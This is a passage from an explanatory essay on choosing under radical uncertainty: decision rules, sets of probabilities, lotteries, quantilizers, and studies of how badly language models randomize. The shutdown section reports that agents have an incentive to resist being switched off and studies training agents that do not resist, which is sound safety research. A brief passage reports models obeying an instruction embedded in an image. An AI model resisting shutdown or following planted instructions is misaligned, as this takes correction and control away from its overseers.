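Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz proved in a 1972 paper that a few mild-looking conditions force an agent to ignore everything except each option's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the proof. It assumes that preferences are transitive, that relabelling the patterns makes no difference, that splitting them makes no difference, and that an option which is at least as good under every pattern is at least as good overall. With payoffs of 0 and 4, the proof runs as follows:

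1. When there are two patterns, a plan that pays 0, 4 is as good as one that pays 4, 0, since only the labels differ.
2. Split the first pattern in two. The plans now pay 0, 0, 4 and 4, 4, 0, and they are still equally good.
3. Relabelling turns 4, 4, 0 into 0, 4, 4. So 0, 0, 4 is as good as 0, 4, 4.
4. A plan that pays 0, 3, 4 is at least as good as the former and no better than the latter, so it is equally good too.

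The middle number therefore can't matter. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision methods, treats this theorem as a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. The 2020 post concludes nearly the opposite, that considering only the two extremes is too restrictive and the conditions should be reexamined. The third step shows why. A plan that pays 0, 4, 4 is never worse than one that pays 0, 0, 4 and is sometimes much better, so anyone who thinks every improvement should count will reject the conclusion.

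Gustafsson turns this conflict into an impossibility theorem. No rule can be transitive, treat two patterns symmetrically when neither is more probable, ignore how the possibilities are divided, ignore added options and count every improvement. Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend assigning equal probabilities. Critics object that the result then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, but the same is true of any rule that satisfies the other four conditions. This defence shows only that rival rules have faults too. The county still has no better way to decide whether it has one market or two.

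Gustafsson considers a principled way of dividing up the possibilities, which separates two of them only if some possible option would have different outcomes in each. This would probably produce an enormous number of separate possibilities, because for almost any two, someone can think up an option that distinguishes them.

### Whether anything favours one rule

A board that accepts Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions still has to choose α. The agent selects plan 2 if α is 0.2 and plan 3 if α is 0.3, and no fact about the outbreak favours either number. Vermeule concludes that the choice of α is unavoidably arbitrary, and that decision theory gives no priority to pessimistic values. Vermeule adds that it may be unclear which option is the cautious one, because unchecked climate change could be catastrophic, but so could an economic contraction severe enough to prevent it.

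*Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of TU Delft lecture slides, recommends some rules on practical grounds. It suggests maximin for people in charge of health or safety, and minimax regret for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. The suggestion for officials concerns their comfort more than the patients' health. The one for health and safety seems better, but it may be a reason to change the payoffs in the table instead. Suppose the board thinks a week in which the bus treats nobody would be a disaster, and scores it at −10 instead of 0. Then equal probabilities, maximin and minimax regret all select plan 2, and so does the Hurwicz rule unless α is above about 0.79. The board now has a first-order reason for plan 2 that hardly depends on the rule. Designers should therefore check that the payoffs express what the board cares about before they argue over rules.

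When the payoffs are right and the rules still disagree, the axioms could give some boards a reason to choose one rule over another. A board convinced that splitting a pattern mustn't affect the choice has a reason to reject equal probabilities. If it is also convinced that adding plans mustn't change how the existing ones rank, it has a reason to reject minimax regret.

But people also disagree about the axioms. The philosopher Schwarz points out that Gustafsson's theorem depends on five conditions, many of them contested. The economist Nehring argues that a choice that aims to be robust should depend on which options are available. If so, minimax regret's sensitivity to added plans would be acceptable. The Delft lecturer gave no weight to the condition about splitting, and so favoured equal probabilities. Some axioms also do little more than restate the attitude they are supposed to justify.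 Vermeule's example is a cautious rule that its inventors derived from an axiom of aversion to uncertainty, which is an axiom that someone without that aversion has no reason to accept.

The axioms therefore give the board reasons, but they may not settle the choice. If the board finds all of the conditions attractive, it has to give one up, and it may have no reason to give up one rather than another, in which case it is picking a rule. Once the board has adopted maximin, the agent has a first-order reason for plan 2, just as it had one to go south once the board decided to treat the most serious cases first. An honest explanation would mention both that reason and the fact that the board picked maximin.

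### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians think this debate starts from a mistake. Savage, who had proposed minimax regret, later proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as though it had a probability for every possibility and were maximising expected utility. On this view, an agent that claims to have no probabilities either reveals some through its choices or violates one of the axioms.

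The rules above support part of this objection. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a standard analysis of maximin and minimax regret as a game in which Nature chooses the probabilities that hurt the agent most. If the game has an equilibrium, the option the rule selects also has the highest expected utility under Nature's probabilities. For maximin, those probabilities make an outbreak on farms certain, so an agent that selects plan 2 because it has no idea where the disease will spread acts as if it were sure the disease will spread through farms.

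Minimax regret chooses as if schools and the market each had a probability of one half. Under those probabilities plan 4 treats 20 patients on average, but so do plans 1 and 3. No probabilities make plan 4 the only best plan, because tossing a coin between plans 1 and 3 would do as well on average under three of the patterns and better in care homes. In other cases no such equilibrium exists, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives an example in which minimax regret selects an option that is not best under any probabilities.

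Many people violate Savage's axioms even after reflection. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow. If both bets also pay out on black, most switch to the yellow bet. No probabilities fit both preferences, because preferring red to yellow means giving red the higher probability, and adding the probability of black to both bets can't reverse that. A Bayesian will call one of these choices a mistake, but others think it is sensible to favour bets with known odds.

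Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that without information any choice of initial probabilities is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. John Kay and Mervyn King make a similar argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). The economist Binmore notes that Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he termed a small world, though Savage never made clear how large a world has to be before the theory stops applying.

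Spreading probabilities evenly, as a Bayesian might suggest for an agent with no information, has the same problem here as it did with the two markets, and the problem also arises for quantities. Chandler shows in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an agent can't spread its probabilities evenly over both a quantity and its reciprocal. Suppose the county knows only that the number of cases doubles every one to four days. If the agent spreads its probabilities evenly over the doubling time, the chance that cases double in under two days is 1/3. But the county could equally well have said that there are between a quarter and one doubling per day. If the agent spreads its probabilities evenly over that rate, the chance of the same event is 2/3.

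More importantly for the county, the Bayesian view wouldn't remove the arbitrariness even if it were correct. Suppose the agent must have definite probabilities and treats schools, farms and care homes as equally likely. It will favour plan 3 over plan 1 if its probability for the market is above 1/3, and plan 1 if it is below. Savage's axioms require the agent to have some number but don't supply one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends definite probabilities but still allows that the same evidence may permit several of them. If 0.30 and 0.35 are both permissible, the agent's arbitrary choice between them determines which plan it favours.

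### Sets of probabilities

A decision maker can keep every probability that the evidence doesn't exclude, instead of choosing a single one or using none at all. Elga illustrates the appeal with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at exactly 54%. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better.

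An agent with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing between options. Chandler lists the main candidates. Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Gamma-maximax selects the one whose highest expected value is highest. Other rules only determine which options are permissible. E-admissibility permits an option if at least one probability in the range makes it best. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it under every probability in the range.

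In the two-valley example, the probability that the north is needier lies between 0.1 and 0.8. Depending on that probability, sending the bus north treats between 12 and 26 patients on average, and sending it south treats between 14 and 28. Gamma-maximin and gamma-maximax both select the south. E-admissibility and maximality permit either valley, since the north is the better choice at 0.8 and the south is better at 0.1.

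The two permissive rules can disagree when there are more than two options. In the outbreak, suppose the board is confident only that each pattern has at least a 5% chance. Plan 4 beats plan 1 if the market is likely enough, beats plan 3 if schools are more likely than the market, and beats plan 2 under many probabilities. Maximality therefore permits plan 4. But no single set of probabilities makes it the best plan, so E-admissibility excludes it. Excluding it seems better, because an agent using maximality could select a plan that nobody with an acceptable opinion about the outbreak would choose.

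The permissive rules best reflect the lack of evidence. They rule out options that the evidence counts against and let the agent pick any of the others. But this freedom causes problems when the agent has to pick more than once.

### Elga's two bets

Elga asks what such an agent should do when offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. H can be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

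| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. If its probability for H is *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking when *p* is below 0.6, and bet B when *p* is above 0.4. At least one of these conditions always holds, so an agent with a definite probability takes at least one bet.

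Suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule that considers each bet separately allows the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. The agent would then gain nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5. Elga finds it absurd to call this rational, and concludes that perfectly rational agents have definite probabilities.

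A county's agent could make the same mistake with staffing contracts. Suppose one contract pays off if the outbreak hits the north and another pays off if it hits the south. The agent could refuse each one on the reasonable ground that the evidence didn't favour it, and miss a gain that taking both would have guaranteed.

Isaac Levi, who developed a permissive rule of this kind, accepted that an agent may refuse both bets. He thought requiring an agent to act on the same probability each time would make its judgements too rigid. Most people who defend sets of probabilities would probably prefer to avoid the loss, and Elga discusses several ways to do so.

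The agent could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, and would then take both bets. But it would also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, even though it had a range because the evidence supported no exact number. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) adds that midpoint betting doesn't always match the behaviour of any agent with definite probabilities, so the rule is even worse than Elga had thought.

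Alternatively, the agent could narrow its range to fit the choice it has just made. Refusing bet A makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6, so the agent would now work with 0.6 to 0.8 and take bet B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's opinion without any new evidence. Under this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, though their choice of clothes has no bearing on the weather.

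Leaving the opinion alone and having the agent plan seems more natural. When the agent refuses bet A, it also resolves to take bet B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If someone offers her bet B alone, she may refuse it. If she has already refused bet A, she may not, because that would break her plan, yet the money at stake and her opinion about rain are the same. Elga can't see why breaking a plan should count against an action if Sally doesn't mind breaking it. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational by itself but refusing both is not. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, answer that people who keep their plans do better at getting what they want.

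Elga's reply is less of a problem for people who design agents. Sally has already refused bet A and is deciding about one remaining bet. A designer is deciding how the agent will handle a series of choices, and can see that an agent that keeps its plans will never give up a certain $5. This gives the designer a first-order reason to build such an agent, even if the agent itself would have no such reason to keep its plan once it had refused bet A.

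Chandler argues instead that the calculation above is wrong because it values each bet as if the other didn't exist. An agent that knows bet B is coming should consider its own later choice when deciding about bet A. Elga conceded in 2012 that this rescues gamma-maximin. If the agent takes bet A, it will later take bet B too, because both together guarantee $5 while bet A alone could be worth −$5 on average. If it refuses bet A, it will refuse bet B as well, because bet B alone could be worth −$7.50. The choice about bet A is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the agent takes both bets. Chandler finds that the most permissive rules still allow an agent with this foresight to refuse both.

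Another drawback of gamma-maximin, which Elga also mentions, is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. A county that wants its agent to order surveys when they are worth the price should be wary of this rule, because it might make the agent pay not to see one.

Keeping plans therefore looks like the better remedy for an agent that picks often, but it has drawbacks too. The agent needs a record of its earlier picks. If the county runs several copies of the agent, they have to share that record, because otherwise one copy could refuse bet A and another could refuse bet B without either breaking its rule. If the agent must keep every later choice consistent with its first pick, a pick it had no reason to favour can shape its decisions for months. The agent should follow the plan only where breaking it could lead to a combination of choices that is worse whatever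 happens, and should reconsider the plan when new evidence arrives.

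## Making the pick by lottery, default or convention

A permissive rule can let the clinic agent send the bus to either valley, but the agent still has to pick one. People in this position tend to fall back on a habit. In his 1937 article, Keynes described three such habits, which he thought save "our faces as rational, economic men". Vermeule lists them as extrapolating from the present, keeping the status quo and copying other people, and adds drawing lots, which Keynes didn't mention.

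### Extrapolation, the status quo and convention

An agent that extrapolates assumes that the future will be like the present. If the north valley was needier last month, the agent sends the bus north again. Vermeule suspects the reasoning is that when things could change in any direction, no direction is better justified than a straight line. But extrapolation requires knowing the present, and the county doesn't know which valley is needier now. Extrapolation is also misleading when the agent's own picks produced the records. If the bus spent the whole month in the north, the county has records only of northern patients, and an agent that extrapolates from them will keep sending the bus north indefinitely.

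Keeping the status quo can be sensible because change uses resources and its gains may be speculative. If the bus is already parked in the north valley, leaving it there saves fuel, which is a first-order reason. When switching uses no extra resources, staying put is as arbitrary as any other pick. Sometimes keeping the status quo isn't possible. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, can require officials to decide by a deadline whether a species is threatened, and the clinic agent can't leave the bus in the garage. The agent's designers would also have to define the status quo, which could mean last night's valley or the timetable the county used before it had an agent.

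Copying others makes sense if they may be better informed. But suppose ten charities also work in the two valleys. The first guessed north, the second followed the first, and so on. The clinic agent then sees ten organisations agreeing on the basis of a single guess. Economists call this an information cascade. If ten charities are treating people in the north, that may even be a reason to go south. Vermeule adds that copying suits markets, where many people face similar decisions, better than it suits an office whose decision nobody else has to make.

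Convention works best when the point is to match other people. Vermeule quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's example of an imaginary administrator who explains that he flipped a coin to choose which side of the road people would drive on, because one side seemed as good as the other. Once everyone drives on the right, each driver has an excellent first-order reason to do the same. Breyer therefore denied that a coin flip would justify changing sides later.

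### What a lottery adds to a whim

If none of these habits fits, the agent could take whichever valley comes up first in its processing, or it could draw lots. Neither method uses a first-order reason, but *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone 2014) treats them as different. It distinguishes picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as ways to select when the known reasons don't single out an option, and argues that each can be appropriate in different circumstances. Stone's "picking" is narrower than the sense used for the clinic so far, since it excludes lotteries. It covers the shopper who reaches for a can without thinking about which one.

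The difference matters because a whim has causes that nobody has examined. A dispatcher with cousins in the north may believe he sent the bus there for no reason. In an earlier book, *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone argued that a lottery is valuable because it keeps reasons, including bad ones, out of the selection. Vermeule makes the same point about officials, whose guesses may reflect a bias they aren't aware of. Because a lottery also keeps out good reasons, the agent should first check that it has none left.

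To get this benefit, the agent has to decide which result means north before it tosses the coin, and accept the first result. If it keeps tossing until it gets north, it is following a whim.

A lottery is also quick. Some legal scholars have argued that a long custody dispute can harm a child more than the child would gain from living with the better parent, so tossing a coin at the outset might be the best available procedure. Vermeule accepts that argument and extends it to regulators whose investigations might do damage, for example by alerting terrorists to a weakness in a nuclear plant. American judges have mostly been hostile to coin flips by officials. Speed alone doesn't favour a coin over a fixed default, which is just as fast.

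### The coin as a hedge

In the version of the clinic's problem where the bus treats 100 patients in the right valley and none in the wrong one, tossing a fair coin to choose the valley means that 50 patients are treated on average, whichever valley is right. The agent can tell the board that figure in advance. It can't give a figure for either valley, because going north treats 100*p* patients on average and going south treats 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is the unknown probability that the north is the right valley. If the agent uses maximin and counts average numbers of patients, it has a first-order reason to toss, because the lowest possible average is 50 for the coin and 0 for either fixed pick. The economist Howard Raiffa made a similar point in 1961 about Ellsberg's puzzles. Someone betting on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours can toss a coin to choose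 the colour and then has an even chance of winning.

A Bayesian will object that one of the valleys is always at least as good as the coin, because the coin's average lies halfway between the averages for the two valleys. At a *p* of 0.6, for example, going north treats 60 on average. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the general version of this argument. The expected utility of a random mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its options, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The argument is correct, but it helps only an agent that has some value for *p*.

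Another objection, which applies even without a *p*, is that the hedge disappears once the coin has landed. If it comes up north, nobody has learned anything about the valleys, and the bus will treat either 100 patients or none, just as if the agent had gone north without tossing. The figure of 50 was an average over both results of the toss, and one of them can no longer happen.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose the bus could also park at a crossroads between the valleys, where it would treat 40 patients for certain. Before the toss, the maximin agent prefers the coin, at 50, to the crossroads, at 40. If the coin picks north, the agent then compares the crossroads with going north, where it might treat nobody, and drives to the crossroads. It would do the same if the coin picked south, so it always treats 40 patients, although following the coin would treat 50 on average for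 every value of *p*. As with Elga's two bets, its designers have a reason to make it keep to its plan. But that reason supports only the plan, and would not comfort a board member who learned afterwards that the coin had sent the bus to the wrong valley.

Tossing a coin many times can give the agent a more lasting hedge. Suppose the bus makes ten trips before laboratory results show which valley was in need each night. The table gives the number of patients the bus will have treated.

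| Plan for ten nights | Same valley in need every night | Valley in need switches every night |
|---|---|---|
| Always go north | 1,000 or 0 | 500 |
| Toss once and keep to the result | 1,000 or 0 | 500 |
| Alternate between the valleys | 500 | 1,000 or 0 |
| Toss again every night | 500 on average | 500 on average |

Tossing once and keeping to the result is a fair lottery, but it doesn't hedge against a lasting need in the other valley. Alternating is the better hedge if the same valley is in need throughout, because it is certain to treat exactly 500 patients. But it can treat nobody if the need also alternates. With a fresh toss every night, the chance of treating nobody in ten nights is 1 in 1,024 under either pattern of need, or any other that doesn't depend on the tosses.

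If results come back sooner, visiting both valleys also provides information. Icard compares this to ordering in a restaurant, where someone who always orders the dish they know will never find a better one. Alternating between the valleys would also produce records from both, but flipping a coin is safer if the need follows a weekly pattern that the county hasn't noticed.

### Choices that must be unpredictable

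The case for randomness is much stronger when someone is trying to guess what the agent will do. Suppose a guard can cover only one of two sites each night, and an attacker succeeds only at the unguarded site. The first site is worth 3 to the attacker and the second is worth 1. If the guard covers the first with probability *g*, attacking it yields 3(1 − *g*) on average, and attacking the second yields *g*. An attacker who knows *g* will choose the site with the higher average, so the guard does best by making the averages equal. They are equal when *g* is 3/4, which gives the attacker an average of 0.75 at either site. The attacker would get 1 at the second site if the guard always covered the first, and would average 1.5 at the first if the guard chose by tossing a fair coin.

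The guard therefore has a first-order reason to cover the first site three nights in four on average. But no such reason determines where the guard should stand tonight, because the attacker's best strategy is to attack the first site with probability 1/4, and against that strategy the guard loses 0.75 on average at either site. If the attacker hits the first site while the guard is at the second, the guard can fully explain the choice by justifying the policy and showing that a fair draw selected the second site.

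Icard explains that the Bayesian argument doesn't cover a case like this because it assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. That assumption is false when an attacker learns the guard's policy before acting. A guard who is sure that the chance of an attack on the first site is 40% does better to stand there every night, but anyone who can guess the forecast can also guess where the guard will be. The guard can safely publish a randomized policy, since an attacker who knows it still gets 0.75, but has to keep each night's draw secret until the night is over.

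### Quantilizers

Designers can also use random selection to protect against their own mistakes. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor considered an agent that scores actions with a formula that is only roughly right. Suppose the county scores schedules by patients seen per hour. Among millions of possible schedules, the highest-scoring one may turn away everyone with a complicated illness, and an agent that always takes the top score would then choose it.

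A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a process the designers already trust, such as human dispatchers writing schedules. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws from that fraction at random in proportion to the original probabilities. If *q* is 1, it imitates the dispatchers, and as *q* shrinks, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the top-scoring action.

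Because a quantilizer draws at random from a fraction *q* of the base distribution, it can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. So for any harm that the score overlooks, its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If 1 in 10,000 of the dispatchers' schedules would be a disaster, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 selects a disastrous one at most 1 time in 1,000. Taylor also proved that no other selection method gets a higher expected score while keeping every possible kind of harm within this limit.

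A quantilizer seems to have a first-order reason to prefer some schedules in the best tenth, because they score higher than others. Its designers make it ignore those differences because they don't trust the score enough to rank schedules within that tenth. This is like treating two valleys as tied when their scores differ by less than the model's error, except that here a very high score is itself a reason for suspicion.

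The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the dispatchers often wrote dangerous schedules, the quantilizer would often draw from dangerous ones, and if they almost never wrote an excellent schedule, it would rarely find one either. Lowering *q* to improve performance also loosens the limit on harm. The risk adds up with repeated use, so over 1,000 nights the quantilizer in the example could cause one disaster on average, compared with a tenth of one for the dispatchers. If a disaster requires a sequence of ten unusual steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately, it could multiply the risk by as much as (1/*q*)¹⁰. Drawing once from a distribution of whole plans avoids this compounding, but the agent then needs a distribution of such plans that it can trust.

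### Agents trained to choose stochastically

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Elliott Thornley proposes random choice as part of a solution in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024). Thornley suggests training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good ten-hour run to a bad one. But, much like Chang's taster with pie and sorbet, it would have no preference between a ten-hour run and a five-hour run, even if one of them were slightly improved.

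*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to train this. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The training grouped runs into series and reduced the reward for coins whenever an agent repeated a run length it had already chosen in the same series. The agent had no memory of its earlier runs, so it couldn't alternate between lengths. Its best policy was to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as it could in each run. The trained agents came close to doing both, while agents with an ordinary reward for coins reliably chose one length. This fits Icard's broader thesis that randomness can help an agent with limited memory, even one that is otherwise ideal.

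Random pressing doesn't sound like much of a safeguard by itself, because an agent that presses the button half the time still delays its shutdown half the time. Thornley argues that the random pressing is evidence that the agent doesn't care how long it runs before shutdown, and that such an agent shouldn't give anything up to change that length. Resisting shutdown usually means giving something up, so an agent that resisted would end up with slightly worse results at each length. Avoiding that loss is like taking the larger box with the extra $20 when one can't rank the holidays.

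It is harder to establish whether trained agents would follow this further principle, and coin-collecting experiments on small grids can't settle that for a capable language model. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by committing in advance to choices that amount to a complete ranking, in which case it might acquire a preference about shutdown. Sami Petersen has described a decision rule meant to avoid sure losses without completing the ranking, so the gain may not require a complete ranking.

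### Whether language models can pick fairly

Quantilizers and guards depend on draws that are really random, and some language models make such draws badly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 tasks that called for a random choice, and ran each task 50 times with written reasoning switched off. When asked in English for a fair coin toss, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time. A fair coin would come up heads that often in 50 tosses less than once in a million tries. In Chinese, the same model answered heads 54% of the time, which is consistent with a fair coin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, and when asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, it gave the same number every time.

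Some of the causes were ones nobody would think to check. The researchers showed the models four copies of the same rose, one of them with a 1% blur that people don't notice at a glance. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose 44 times out of 50. In another task, the picture contained an instruction to select B, and most models usually did, even though they had been told to choose at random. For the clinic, a stray phrase in a road report could therefore determine where the bus goes.

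In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini models on a version of the guard's problem. They told the models to inspect one of four servers, giving each an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. Choosing this way would let 75% of attacks succeed. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B nearly 30%, leaving A and D almost unguarded. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time. The figure was the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model they tested on this problem, and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

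Models do worse on harder distributions. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for 100 separate draws on each of 448 problems. A model passed a problem if a statistical test couldn't clearly distinguish its answers from true random draws. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 5%, while a very small Qwen 3.5 model passed almost 18%. Letting the models reason helped somewhat. Several models that did well overall failed every problem that involved shuffling a short list, so a designer who wants an agent's options in random order shouldn't ask the model to shuffle them.

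General ability evidently doesn't make a model good at choosing randomly, and some training may make it worse. Gu and colleagues measured the probabilities Qwen3-8B assigned when asked for a random digit. The finished model put 66% on a single digit. The version from before its later training put no more than 14% on any digit, much closer to the correct 10%. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, didn't solve the problem within usable limits. Models released since these tests may do better, but a designer can't infer that from their scores on mathematics or coding.

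### Position as a hidden tiebreaker

Most agents are never told to pick at random. They have to choose from a list, and the order of the list can decide the choice, as a coin toss would. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. It randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of position separately. The table shows the estimated share of the time each model would pick a product from its most and least favoured positions if all eight products were identical. An unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time.

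| Model | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the position effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list with no images. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller or designer still correcting for the old bias would have made things worse. The three main models in the study are now old.

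A tiebreaker should matter only when there is a tie, but position also overrode real reasons. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first helped it about as much as halving its price. An agent with this bias buys worse products because of where they are on the page.

The order in which offers arrive can also affect an agent's choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents for customers negotiate with agents for restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents tended to accept early proposals. They also got worse results when a search returned more businesses. In one market, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the preference for early proposals contributed, because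 the first offers are more likely to be poor when the list is longer. If such agents became common, businesses would have a reason to compete on reply speed.

### Drawing lots outside the model

Giving the model a random number tool is an improvement, but it can fail in ways that are easy to miss. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the programs called a standard random number function and still produced repetitive results. Such functions compute their numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the system running the code seemed to use the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always comply, and runs at nearly the same moment could still favour certain numbers. When a model invented its own seed, the original bias returned.

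The models struggled to produce randomness but were much better at using it when someone else supplied it. Qwen3 models with four billion parameters or more could turn random numbers between 0 and 1 into evenly distributed digits. For a choice between two valleys, the model need only report which options are acceptable. An ordinary program can then draw a number from the operating system's random generator, send the bus north if the number is below 0.5, and book the trip directly, so that the model has no chance to override the draw. For the guard, the threshold would be 0.75.

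The agent still has to know when to hand the choice over, and varying the order of the options can help. The program can run the model many times, listing the north valley first in half of the runs. If the model selects north whichever valley comes first, something about the north is probably driving the choice, and the designers can try to identify it. If it mostly selects whichever valley is listed first, it has shown no preference worth following, and the program should draw lots. With more than two options, the program itself should shuffle them for every run.

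People who see only the result may doubt that there was a draw. Vermeule notes that an agency could falsely claim to have flipped a coin, and that a suspicious court could ask to watch the toss. A county can make its draw easier to verify by recording beforehand which numbers mean north, and by using a source that outsiders can check, such as the last digit of that evening's public lottery. The guard can't use a public number that the attacker will see in time, so he needs a private draw with a sealed record that an inspector can open later.

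## Acting on trained judgement that cannot be put into words

If the clinic agent has acquired tacit judgement from its ten years of trips, drawing lots would waste it. But a model that learned nothing useful would also name a valley without being able to explain why, so the board needs a way to tell the two apart that doesn't depend on their giving reasons.

### When to trust an intuition

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Tacit judgement, as used here, must also be reliable, so feeling sure that you recognise a face isn't enough.

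In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein work out when to expect such judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions worked. They describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they did it. Researchers then asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings later went into a training programme for new nurses.

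Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. It develops only when the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander's unease deserves attention. A trader's feeling about a share deserves less, because if public information predicted the future price, the current price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Skilled poker players, for example, lose many hands. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because people can feel sure of an intuition without having the skill to justify it.

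### Applying the two conditions to AI

A trained model gets its practice from examples and can use weaker cues than people can. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein cite, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same approach more consistently. So an agent that learned only to imitate the county's dispatchers might still choose better than they did. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, statistical methods did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

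But misleading feedback can train a model badly, as it can a person. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them. The clinic agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it has learned to treat pharmacy orders as a sign of need. The doctor on the bus writes prescriptions in the north valley, orders there go up, and the agent sends the bus north again. The bus finds patients every time, so the records seem to confirm the agent's judgement.

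A model can also learn a cue that works only in one place. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply when researchers tested it on outside data. It had been relying on traces of a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients.

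One-off choices under radical uncertainty usually meet neither condition. When a new disease reaches the county, ten years of trips may contain nothing like it, and the agent has had no chance to learn from earlier outbreaks. Its model will still produce a score for each valley, perhaps a very high one for the north. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals skilled at one task are often asked to do another at which they have no skill, and that neither they nor observers can easily tell where their skill ends. They also mention Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The clinic agent's designers should therefore not count the high score as a first-order reason, and should fall back on a decision rule or a lottery. The agent can still rule out options using whatever it learned that may still apply, such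 as how long the drive takes in snow.

### How a track record becomes a reason

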